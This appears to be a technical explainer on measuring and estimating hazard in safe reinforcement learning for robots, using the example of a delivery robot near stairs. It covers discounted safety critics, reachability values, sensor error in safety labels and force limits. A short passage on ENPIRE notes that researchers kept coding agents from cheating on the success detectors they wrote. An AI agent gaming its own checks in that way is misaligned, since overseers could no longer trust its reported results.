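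A policy can also use better information to reduce the danger. In the tank experiments, the safest controllers that measured the level kept it within range in every test run, compared with about 99% of runs for the safest controllers that relied on the clock and their own past actions.

### What discounting does to the number

Many safety critics include a discount factor. *Recovery RL* (2020), which trains a second policy to steer the agent out of danger, uses the recursion

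$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The factor $1 - c(s)$ ends the sum at the first failure, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's construction. The new element is $\gamma$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen in 100 steps scores $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of falling immediately. A discounted critic therefore doesn't output the probability of failure, although descriptions of such critics can suggest that it does. *Recovery RL* calls its estimate a "discounted future probability", but *Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes its critic as estimating the probability of future failure, without mentioning a discount.

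The difference matters to an engineer who sets a threshold. Suppose the robot stops when its score exceeds 0.2, because the engineer accepts a 20% risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to fall carries on until the fall is 160 steps away, which leaves plenty of time, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it carries on until only 15 steps remain. The score also depends on how often the software makes decisions. If a fall is certain to happen in 100 seconds and $\gamma = 0.99$, the score is 0.37 at one decision per second but 0.00004 at ten.

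Designers accept this distortion because the undiscounted equation can have more than one solution. For a robot that parks safely and stays there forever, the equation reduces to $\rho = \rho$, which any number satisfies, so learning never corrects a bad initial guess. With a discount, it becomes $\rho = \gamma\rho$, and the only solution is 0. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank task did not have this problem because every episode ended after 16 steps. They also considered discounting the risk, but warned that this underestimates it.

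A discounted score is an exact probability in a modified problem, where every episode may also end for an unrelated reason, with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each step. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prove that their discounted safety value is the probability of getting through such an episode without a violation. One minus that value is the probability of a violation before the random end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the random end comes after about 100 steps on average.

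For a small and steady hazard, the discounted score is close to the probability of failing within 100 steps. A robot with a 0.001 chance of falling at each step has a discounted score of 0.090 and a 100-step probability of 0.095. At 0.01 per step, the figures are 0.50 and 0.63. The two differ most when the danger is a known distance away, such as a staircase the robot is heading towards.

Discounting the probability of success is less harmful than discounting the probability of failure, because it makes an agent look less safe than it is rather than safer. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. With discounting, a robot that is certain to arrive safely in 100 steps scores 0.37 instead of 1.

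Pan and colleagues correct the score by dividing it by the average value of $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes, where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal. In FrozenLake, a small grid task with slippery ice, the corrected scores were much closer to the true probabilities. However, a corrected score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability of success. A similar correction for hazard would need the average of $\gamma^T$ over episodes that ended in failure, which people want to avoid collecting.

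A discounted hazard still gives some information about the true hazard. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that discounting does not change which states have some chance of success under a fixed policy. By the same reasoning, a discounted hazard is zero exactly where the true hazard is zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted value to derive a lower bound on the expected number of steps before failure. For the robot with a 0.01 chance of falling at each step, the bound is 69 steps and the true average is 100.

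### Whether failure is still avoidable

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces the probability of failure under a given policy with a test of whether the best available policy could still avoid it. It starts from a failure margin $h(s)$, which is negative in the unsafe set, and defines the value of a state as the lowest margin on the best path from there. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $f(s,a)$, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, write the value as

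$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

The maximum picks the action with the best future. The minimum ensures that a good future cannot make up for a violation now.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving straight at the stairs at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by at most 0.5 metres per second in each one-second step. If it brakes as hard as possible, it moves 1 metre in the first second and 0.5 metres in the next, and then stops. With 2 metres to the edge, its margins are 2, 1 and 0.5, so $V = 0.5$. With 1.2 metres to the edge, they are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.3, so $V = -0.3$. In the second case, the fall is already inevitable even though the robot is still more than a metre from the edge.

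States like this are unrecoverable. Tabbara and colleagues use the term "backward reachable set" for all states with a negative value, including the failures themselves. The complementary idea is the viability kernel, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines as the states from which some policy can keep the agent out of the unsafe set forever. The states that a particular policy keeps safe form a subset of this kernel, so a robot that is certain to fall under its current policy may be safe under a better one.

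The word "recoverable" is ambiguous for this reason. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value function for a humanoid robot's existing walking policy and marked the first state that the function predicted to be "non-recoverable". Here the term means that the existing policy will fail from that state, although another controller might still have kept the robot on its feet.

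Hamilton-Jacobi methods also treat uncertainty differently, by assuming the worst case. In Rao and colleagues' definition, a state belongs to the viability kernel only if the policy can cope with every disturbance that the model allows. If a person in the corridor might step in front of the robot, the method assumes that the person will do so at the worst moment. A 1% chance of an unavoidable collision therefore has the same effect as a 90% chance. This gives a strong guarantee when the modeled disturbances are complete and realistic, but if they include every possible human movement, the robot could not leave the storeroom.

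When the next state is partly random, Rao and colleagues average the value over the possible outcomes. Averaging margins can hide a rare accident. If a step leads to a margin of 1 metre with probability 0.99 and −0.5 metres with probability 0.01, the average is 0.985 metres, which is positive and so indicates a safe state despite the 1% chance of an accident.

Exact solutions are practical only for systems with few variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. Learned versions usually train a critic towards the discounted target

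$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min\left\{h(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}$$

The discount makes learning stable, as it does for hazard probability, but it also mixes the present margin into the forecast. For example, if a robot without brakes has a recorded margin that stays at 1 metre for 100 steps and then drops to −0.5, its value at the start is about +0.45 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The positive value marks the state as safe, although the margin is certain to become negative. The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so programs often raise $\gamma$ gradually during training.

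El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, object that earlier learning methods gained stability by changing what the value meant. In their formulation, each future margin is multiplied by the discount before the minimum is taken. The value for the robot without brakes is then $0.99^{100} \times (-0.5)$, or about −0.18. The sign is right, but the size is no longer a distance in metres. Their results cover systems without random transitions.

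In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the slow spread of information about distant failures seems to have weakened warnings more than discounting did. On flat ground in simulation, a critic trained on the discounted target, which looks one step ahead, gave 22% of the possible warning time and classed 49% of the states that led to failure as safe. Removing the explicit discount while still looking one step ahead changed these figures only slightly, to 26% and 47%. A critic trained on margins from many steps ahead gave almost 100% of the possible warning time and classed 0.2% of those states as safe. When the researchers threw balls at a real humanoid, the discounted critic gave 14% of the possible warning time and the many-step critic gave 74%.

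### How the probability of staying safe decays

A robot that works for years in a place where accidents are possible will almost certainly have one eventually. Its probability of ever failing is therefore close to 1 in every state, so it doesn't help the robot choose between states. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of infinite-horizon methods and instead measures how quickly the probability of staying safe declines.

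Let $Z_\pi(t,s)$ be the probability that an agent starting in $s$ is still safe after $t$ steps. It follows the finite-horizon recursion given earlier, with survival in place of failure. After many steps, and if the agent can get from any safe state to any other, it approaches the form

$$Z_\pi(t,s) \approx C\,\phi_\pi(s)\,\kappa_\pi^{\,t}$$

The decay factor $\kappa_\pi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every starting state under the policy. The function $\phi_\pi(s)$ describes how survival depends on the starting state, and $C$ is a constant. $\kappa_\pi$ is the largest eigenvalue of the linear map that takes survival probabilities from one step to the next, and $\phi_\pi$ is the corresponding eigenfunction.

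Consider a robot that is always either in the middle of the corridor or at the edge of the stairs. From the middle, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the middle with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.1. The survival probabilities are then:

| Steps | Starting in the middle | Starting at the edge | Edge divided by middle |
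|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.854 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.854 |

The decay factor is 0.985, so in the long run about 1.5% of the surviving robots fall at each step, wherever they started. After 1,000 steps hardly any robots have survived, but one that started at the edge is still 85% as likely to have survived as one that started in the middle. The ratio of the two survival probabilities therefore still distinguishes the starting positions when both probabilities are close to zero.

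Jang and colleagues scale $\phi_\pi$ so that its highest value is 1. The chance of staying safe from a state also depends on the number of steps and on $C$, so a value of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance. The approximation is less accurate for short trips, as the first rows of the table show.

A program learned from recorded steps to estimate both quantities without a discount. In four simulated tasks, policies that used the estimate balanced reward and safety better than policies from three other methods. In another test, a robot arm carried a bowl of almonds under a policy without any safety check. The estimate dropped when the gripper took a poor hold of the bowl, some time before the almonds spilled.

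### Which measure to use

The next table applies the measures to the robot beside the stairs, which has a 0.01 chance of falling at each time step while it drives.

| Measure | Keeps driving | Stops at once | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of falling within 100 steps | 0.63 | 0 | approving a policy for trips of known length |
| probability of ever falling | 1 | 0 | tasks that always come to an end |
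| discounted score, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.50 | 0 | comparing actions during training |
| expected time to a fall | 100 steps | unlimited | planning for long operation |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value | recoverable | recoverable | deciding when a backup must take over |
| decay factor | 0.99 | 1 | comparing policies that run indefinitely |

A building manager who tolerates one fall in 100,000 trips needs the first measure, calculated from the start of a trip. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies under this kind of limit, capping the probability of a violation during an episode of fixed length. They transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the practical version of their method did not meet all the assumptions behind their guarantees.

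For a warning or a takeover, the hazard probability to use depends on who will be in control afterwards. If an alarm only alerts a person who may be slow to respond, the relevant probability is the one under the current policy. If a backup controller takes over at once, that probability is too pessimistic, and using it would stop a robot whose usual policy is risky but which still has ample room to brake.

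Tabbara and colleagues handle the second case by estimating the margin if the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows a backup safety policy. The robot proceeds if this margin is above a small positive threshold. How well this works depends on the backup policy. A Hamilton-Jacobi value is calculated assuming the best possible braking from now on, so if the real backup policy brakes late, the robot will still reach the hazard from some states with a positive value. Estimating the hazard under the actual backup policy avoids that assumption.

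Where small harms add up, as when the robot leans against people, an expected total cost remains the better measure.

### Chance and ignorance

All the measures so far are defined using the environment's true probabilities. In practice, a program has to estimate these, and its estimates may be poor because it has seen too little data. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, then define a different quantity with the same name. Their agent stores situations it has already encountered. The risk of a state is 0 if it lies within a set distance of a stored situation and 1 otherwise. In an unfamiliar state, the agent follows a cautious baseline policy.

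This second kind of risk measures how unfamiliar a state is. An empty hall that the delivery robot has never visited has a risk of 1, even if nothing in it could cause an accident. The corridor beside the stairs has a risk of 0 once the robot has driven there often enough, however likely it is to slip there. García and Fernández can treat familiar places as safe because they assume that the policy that produced the stored situations never leads to an error. Without that assumption, a low risk would mean only that the robot had been there before.

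More observations reduce uncertainty about the probability of a fall down the stairs, but they don't change that probability. One fall in 100 time steps and 100 falls in 10,000 both suggest a rate of 0.01. In the first case, the true rate could easily be 0.002 or 0.04. In the second, it is very probably close to 0.01.

The two kinds of uncertainty also add up differently over time. Suppose the floor is equally likely to be dry, with a 0.001 chance of a fall at each step, or wet, with a 0.05 chance. The average chance of a fall at the next step is 0.0255. Because the floor stays dry or wet throughout, the probability of falling within 100 steps is 0.10 if it is dry and 0.99 if it is wet, which averages to 0.54. If the robot instead treated every step as an independent 0.0255 chance of a fall, it would put that probability at 0.92.

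Li, Tang and Azizan build this distinction into the state. In their model, the version of the task is fixed throughout an episode, and the agent updates its beliefs about which version it faces. They calculate safety for a physical state and a belief together, so whether a position is safe can depend on the belief. If the delivery robot covers 30 steps without slipping, the probability that the floor is wet falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The probability of a fall in the next 100 steps drops from 0.54 to 0.26, although the floor itself has not changed.

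This calculation requires a list of possible floors and their slip rates, which a learned critic rarely has. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) accounts for uncertainty by training the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which makes the agent more cautious. That is sensible for a robot that is still exploring, but the resulting number combines the hazard probability with a margin for error, so someone who reads 0.3 cannot tell whether to slow the robot down or collect more data.

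A lack of training data can also make an action look safer than it is. In the almond experiment, Jang and colleagues generated 50 possible actions for the arm at each step and ranked them by estimated safety. Choosing the tenth-best action worked better than choosing the best. They attribute this to unfamiliar actions at the top of the ranking, whose safety estimates had little support in the training data.

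## Why a cost that a simulator computes is hard to measure on a robot

To estimate a hazard probability, someone first has to know when a failure has happened. In a simulator, a rule about keeping half a metre from people takes one line of code:

`cost = 1 if distance(robot, person) < 0.5 else 0`

The line works because the simulator already stores every position. Researchers call this exact information privileged state when a real robot's sensors do not supply it. The delivery robot instead has to find each person in a camera image, estimate the distance to the nearest part of their body, work out where its own edges are, and make sure these measurements are all from the same moment.

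Even in a simulator, safe learning is harder when the agent can't access the exact state. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) compares agents that receive exact state with agents that receive small camera images. With images, agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the cost limit, and in five of the eight environments no method learned a useful policy. A real robot also has nothing to supply the cost.

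### Measuring the distance to a person

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured the error at each step. They used a colour-and-depth camera to locate a worker near a KUKA robot arm, tried four kinds of neural network, and checked the results against a motion-capture system that tracked markers on the worker's body.

They started from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It gives the distance at which a robot must begin to respond:

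$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

| Term | Meaning | Value in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | how far the person moves before the robot has slowed down | up to 1.4 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the robot moves while the software reads its joint angles | 5 mm |
| $S_s$ | the robot's stopping distance | left out, because the robot slowed down instead of stopping |
| $C$ | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it | left out, because $Z_d$ already covers it |
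| $Z_d$ | error in the person's position | 10–15 cm in depth within 4 m of the camera, over 50 cm for some body parts at 6 m |
| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's position | about 1 cm |

With the slowest network, the robot would have to start slowing down when a person was up to about 1.6 metres away. Delay accounts for 1.4 metres of that distance, because the specification assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the system can take almost 0.9 seconds to capture an image, find the person and slow the arm. The delay is longest when something happens just after the camera has taken a picture, because most of the processing then has to run twice.

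Delay matters less for a training label than for an emergency response, since software can calculate the label afterwards from time-stamped readings. But the clocks that produce the time stamps have to agree. If the camera's clock is 0.15 seconds behind the robot's, the recorded position of a person walking at 1.6 metres per second is off by 24 centimetres. Bricher and Müller ran the vision software and the robot on separate computers, and synchronised them by having the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera.

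The robot's own position is also less certain than its specifications suggest. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the error in this position as negligible, typically 0.1 millimetres. Bricher and Müller give the same figure for how precisely their arm returns to a previous position, but the position they calculated from its joint angles differed from the manufacturer's model by 7 to 11 millimetres.

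The vision software sometimes failed to find the worker. The researchers also counted depth readings below half a metre as failed detections, because faulty readings are often close to zero. A cost function that treats a failed detection as an empty corridor would therefore return 0 for a person standing less than half a metre from the camera.

### How a position error flips the label

Suppose the delivery robot's distance estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The chance of a wrong label then depends on how close the person is to the half-metre threshold:

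| True distance | Correct label | Chance of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | unsafe | 2% |
| 0.40 m | unsafe | 16% |
| 0.45 m | unsafe | 31% |
| 0.55 m | safe | 31% |
| 0.60 m | safe | 16% |
| 0.70 m | safe | 2% |

A careful robot spends more time just outside the threshold than inside it, so most of its "unsafe" labels can be wrong. Suppose that in one day people are 0.4 to 0.5 metres away for 100 seconds and 0.5 to 0.7 metres away for 800 seconds, with distances spread evenly over each range. The software will correctly label about 68 of the 100 unsafe seconds, but it will also label about 156 safe seconds as unsafe, so about 70% of its "unsafe" labels will be wrong.

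An engineer can reduce the misses by moving the threshold to 0.7 metres. The software then detects 99 of the 100 unsafe seconds, but it labels about 640 of the 800 safe seconds as unsafe. A consistent error is worse than a random one because collecting more data repeats it. If the camera always reads 10 centimetres too far and the threshold is 0.5 metres, the software labels everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 metres away as "safe". Recording a failure margin avoids the sudden jump from 0 to 1, but the margin still contains the measurement error.

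### Height and tilt as signs of a fall

A fall is easier to detect than a near-miss with a person because it shows in the robot's own posture. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot at Google with a cost of 1 when its body was less than 10 centimetres above the ground and 0 otherwise. This is a good proxy for falling on a flat floor, but it would count a robot that lay down gently as fallen and miss one that had toppled against a box.

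By the time the body is that low, it is too late to prevent the fall. The researchers therefore defined a larger set of warning states. For the A1, a state belonged to this set if any of these conditions held:

- body height below 0.2 or above 0.3 metres
- sideways or forward tilt of more than 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees
- sideways speed above 0.5 metres per second
- sideways tilt changing faster than 0.5 radians per second

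When the robot entered a warning state, a recovery policy took over from the policy that was learning the task. In simulation, the recovery policy handed back control once an approximate physical model predicted that the learner would stay out of the warning states. The real robot lacked the computing power for this prediction, so the recovery policy ran for one second at a time. Each step under the recovery policy also took one point off the learner's reward, so the learner was avoiding the warning states, including any that would not have led to a fall.

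| Task on the real robot | Training time | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | from 20% to almost 0 |
| walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at the first update |
| balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% |

The paper reports fewer than five falls in the balancing task, and *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the number as four. The balancing policy had already trained in simulation.

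These results depended on choosing the warning limits well. The researchers took initial values from a theory of when a walking robot can still catch itself, then adjusted them on the real A1 while it acted at random. Any falls during that adjustment would be in addition to those in the table. In a simulated version of the narrow-walking task, halving both speed limits more than doubled the use of the recovery policy and cut reward by 57%. Falls dropped from 335 to 275, but the number varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

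Simple limits on measured quantities did better here than a learned safety critic. In the first round of narrow walking on the real robot, the method from *Recovery RL* also avoided falls, but its recovery policy controlled the robot for 75.6% of the steps. Its critic was trained in simulation on a policy meant to make the robot fall, which probably explains much of why the recovery policy took over so often.

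In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in this kind of training, which updates the learner as if it had chosen the recovery policy's actions. They corrected this by using only the steps on which the learner was in control to update its choices. With this and other changes, simulated robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than with a standard algorithm. But a designer still had to supply the recovery policy and set each robot's safe region as a maximum distance from its normal posture. All the experiments were in simulation, so they did not test how to measure that distance with sensors.

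### Limits on a robot's own position

A robot arm's sensors measure its joint angles much more precisely than a camera can locate a person. Designers therefore often replace "do not hit anything" with limits on where the arm may go. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, set 21 such limits for a KUKA arm that plays air hockey. Fourteen restrict its joint angles, five keep the end of the arm over the table and at the right height, and two keep its elbow and shoulder clear of the table. The software can check all of them from the joint angles once someone has measured the table's position, but none of these checks would detect a spectator's hand on the table.

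Their method, ATACOM, uses the limits to restrict the available actions before anything goes wrong. It writes each limit as $k(s) \le 0$ and adds a variable $\mu$ for the room that is left:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$$

Here $\dot\mu$ is the rate at which the room changes, $u_\mu$ is a control input with a fixed range, and $\alpha(\mu)$ falls to zero as $\mu$ does. Suppose $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$ and $u_\mu$ can go as low as −2 per second. The arm can then approach the table edge at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but at no more than 0.02 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away, so in theory it never reaches the edge.

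In practice, ATACOM still allows small violations. *Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), by ATACOM's developers, explains that the theory assumes continuous control, whereas a computer sends commands at intervals. Suppose an arm should follow a circle of radius 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second. With 50 commands per second, each command sends it straight ahead for 2 centimetres, which takes it 0.4 millimetres outside the circle. Without correction, it would be about 2 centimetres outside after one second, so ATACOM adds a term that pulls the arm back. The article says that more frequent commands can make the remaining violations as small as desired, and that these violations matter little beside sensor noise and imperfect motors.

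Liu and colleagues' results largely support this. In simulation with an accurate model of the arm, 0.1% of training episodes broke a limit, mainly because the arm received 50 commands per second and did not follow them exactly. They then moved a trained policy to a real arm, where its scoring rate dropped from 87% to 12%. After 3,000 practice shots over about 24 hours, the rate rose to 71%, and the largest violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

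The method is less reliable when a limit depends on something outside the robot. In another simulation, a simple controller had to steer a robot between ten moving obstacles. The table shows how often the robot arrived without a collision when the obstacles moved in fixed patterns.

| Obstacles' top speed | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
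|---|---|---|---|
| half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| the same as the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 1.5 times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The middle column is closest to what a real robot would have. Estimating velocity from two positions magnifies their errors. If each position is typically off by 3 centimetres and the two are measured a tenth of a second apart, the velocity is typically off by about 0.4 metres per second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks that estimate the distance to a surface to extend ATACOM to more complicated obstacles, including people. The limits then also depend on how accurate those networks are.

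The developers also say that staying within limits at each step does not guarantee long-term safety. They give the example of an animal that avoids each predator but still ends up surrounded by the group.

### Force limits for different parts of the body

When a robot touches someone, the harm depends on the force, the area of contact and the part of the body. Many arms detect contact from motor torque, since a joint that needs more torque than expected is probably pushing against something. Bricher and Müller set their arm to stop when the external torque exceeded 20 newton-metres in any joint. But different forces can produce the same torque, depending on how far the contact is from the joint. If the push is at right angles, it takes 100 newtons to reach this threshold at 20 centimetres from a joint, but only 25 newtons at 80 centimetres.

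ISO/TS 15066 sets separate force and pressure limits for each part of the body. It also distinguishes a brief impact from sustained contact, such as trapping a hand against a table. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the ISO/TS 15066 requirements for collaborative work.

A robot does not need to measure these forces while it works. Bricher and Müller drove their arm into a measuring device at five speeds, ten times each, using horizontal movements towards the worker and downward movements that could squeeze a body part. From the results they derived a maximum speed for each body part. A cost function could use these speeds directly:

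$$c = \mathbb{1}\left[v > v_{\max}(b) \text{ and } d_b < S_p\right]$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ is a body part and $d_b$ is its distance. This threshold has a much better basis than an arbitrary half metre, because it comes from measured collisions and an agreed limit. The robot can also calculate the cost without hitting anyone.

A cost based on these speed limits is still only a proxy. The limits apply to the tools and movements that the engineers tested, and a sharper tool would produce more pressure at the same speed. The software also has to identify the right body part, but one of the networks often misplaced arms that were partly hidden. The robot would incur a cost for passing someone too fast without touching them, but none for a hundred bumps at a permitted speed. The limits can therefore help define which single contacts are unacceptable, but not how many mild ones a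 budget should allow.

### Letting coding agents write the detector

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) limited the force itself so that eight robot stations could practise without supervision. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, developed policies for tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties. The grippers had a torque cap, so a misaligned part would make the robot stall instead of breaking something. Crossing a limit on the arms' positions or movements ended the episode as a failure and started an automatic reset.

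This arrangement protects the equipment but provides no separate safety cost. An arm that crosses a limit and a pin that misses its hole both count as failures, so the training algorithm cannot set a budget for one without the other.

The coding agents also wrote the programs that decided whether an attempt had succeeded. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and targets for accuracy and speed. For one task, an agent wrote a program that checks in under 150 milliseconds whether the strap of a zip tie passes through its head. The program compares two camera views because a strap can look threaded in one view when it isn't. To prevent cheating, the researchers did not let the agent train on the test recordings or change how they scored the program. The pin detector combines camera images with the gripper's height and force estimates.

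With this system, the agents learned policies that succeeded 99% of the time on several tasks. The method looks promising for detecting harm too, if someone can record enough examples of it. A detector trained only to recognize correctly inserted pins would probably accept a pin that the robot bent while inserting it.

### Harms without a sensor

Some harms are hard to express as a limit on any measurement. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) gives the example of a fast robot on rough ground. People can recognise that it has flipped over or broken a motor but may not be able to list the conditions that lead to these failures.

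Their proxy is reversibility. Before the robot acts, a simulator searches for a way back from the predicted next state to the current one. If it finds none, the software rejects the action. In a simulated room with fifteen obstacles, this method never accepted an unsafe action, but it rejected about 264,000 safe ones with a strict setting and 28,000 with a looser one, out of at most three million.

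The method assumes that a robot can never recover from an unsafe state. That is reasonable for a fall down the stairs, but a robot can bump into a child and then return to exactly where it was. The method also needs a simulator that models the harm. A stack of boxes may look the same after the robot has nudged it close to collapse, and predicting the collapse requires knowing the weight of each box.

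Fear is even harder to measure. The half-metre rule gives a cost of zero when someone jumps back from the delivery robot at a distance of 0.6 metres, even if they jump towards the stairs. Sudden movement could serve as a proxy for fear, but people also step aside out of politeness. A vision-language model might recognise a frightened face, but the only direct evidence of such harms may be what the person says afterwards.

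### Hazards that the sensors cannot reveal

A policy can learn to avoid a hazard it cannot sense if the simulator includes that hazard in the cost during training. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that this doesn't help a safety filter that checks actions while the robot is working, because the filter itself needs the missing information. One response, proposed in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), is to use a compact summary of the robot's past observations to estimate the chance that each possible action will soon cause a violation.

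*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested two hidden hazards on a real robot arm. In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An image was labeled unsafe when an infrared camera showed the wax region as brighter than a set level. A safety filter that used both ordinary and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that used only ordinary images failed in 17.

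This was hard to predict from accuracy figures. A simple classifier distinguished safe from unsafe wax in ordinary images with 87% accuracy, but most of the images showed safe wax. When both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary images removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for infrared images.

A third system received only ordinary images but was trained to predict the infrared ones. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its images revealed almost nothing about the temperature. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when to lift it, so it did so earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Infrared measurements during training can therefore make a cheaper robot that lacks an infrared camera safer, provided someone realises beforehand that temperature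 matters.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Visibly spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. The camera could detect a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only system assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to over half of the movements that caused a spill. A system with a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once.

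Kim and colleagues used these spills to set a stricter threshold for each system, aiming to let through about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The camera-only system had to stop at a predicted probability of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the system with touch. In new trials, both systems spilled rice from 14% of the full bottles. With empty bottles, where there was nothing to spill, the system with touch allowed 60% of the pouring movements and the camera-only system allowed 18%.

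## Estimating hazard probability from observed failures

A sensor that detects a fall only after it happens can still help predict later ones. If the delivery robot records its trips, an engineer can label the states that preceded each fall, and a learning program can use these labels to estimate the hazard probability of similar states. García and Fernández point out that a robot exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before anyone can label it, so collecting the labels requires accidents.

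### Three ways to label the steps before a failure

Suppose the robot falls at step 60 of a trip. The engineer could label all the earlier states 1, because they all led to a fall:

$$y_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{the trip ends in a failure}]$$

If 100 trips pass through a doorway and three of them end in a fall, the average label at the doorway is 0.03. This average is an unbiased estimate of the probability of falling before the end of the trip, under the policy that made those trips. A single label is much less informative. In a trip that ends in a fall, even the robot's first state in the storeroom has the label 1, although nothing was wrong yet. With only a few falls to learn from, a neural network may learn what the storeroom looked like on the days of the falls instead of what made the robot fall.

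Another option is to label only the last $k$ steps before a failure:

$$y_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{a failure occurs within the next } k \text{ steps}]$$

With $k = 5$, steps 55 to 59 have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. The average label now estimates the probability of failing within five steps, so a robot six steps from an unavoidable fall counts as safe.

A safety critic instead turns the discounted recursion described earlier into a training target. For a recorded step in which action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$, the target and the loss are

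$$y = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s', a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure, $a'$ is the next action, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the targets steady. At first, only the fall has a high value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other trips to learn from, the value of the state one step earlier moves towards 0.99, and the value of the state before that moves towards 0.98. After enough updates, the value at the start of the trip reaches 0.55.

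The critic can combine information from different trips. Suppose the robot can enter a doorway from either the storeroom or the lift, and the danger lies beyond the doorway. By chance, all the recorded falls happened on trips from the storeroom. Outcome labels would mark the approach from the lift as safe, but a critic learns one value for the doorway and uses it to update its estimates for both approaches. But the critic's training target includes its own estimate, so an error near the stairs also spreads to earlier states.

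| Method | What it estimates | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| label every state before a failure | probability of failing before the trip ends | a recording that stops just before a fall counts as safe |
| label the last $k$ steps | probability of failing within $k$ steps | more distant dangers count as safe |
| train a safety critic | discounted probability of failing | discounting lowers the estimate, and errors spread backwards |

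### Intrinsic Fear

Intrinsic Fear was an early method that labeled the last few steps. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for agents that repeat accidents they had already learned to avoid. These agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience. As an agent improves, accidents make up a smaller share of that experience, and the network forgets them. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember not to.

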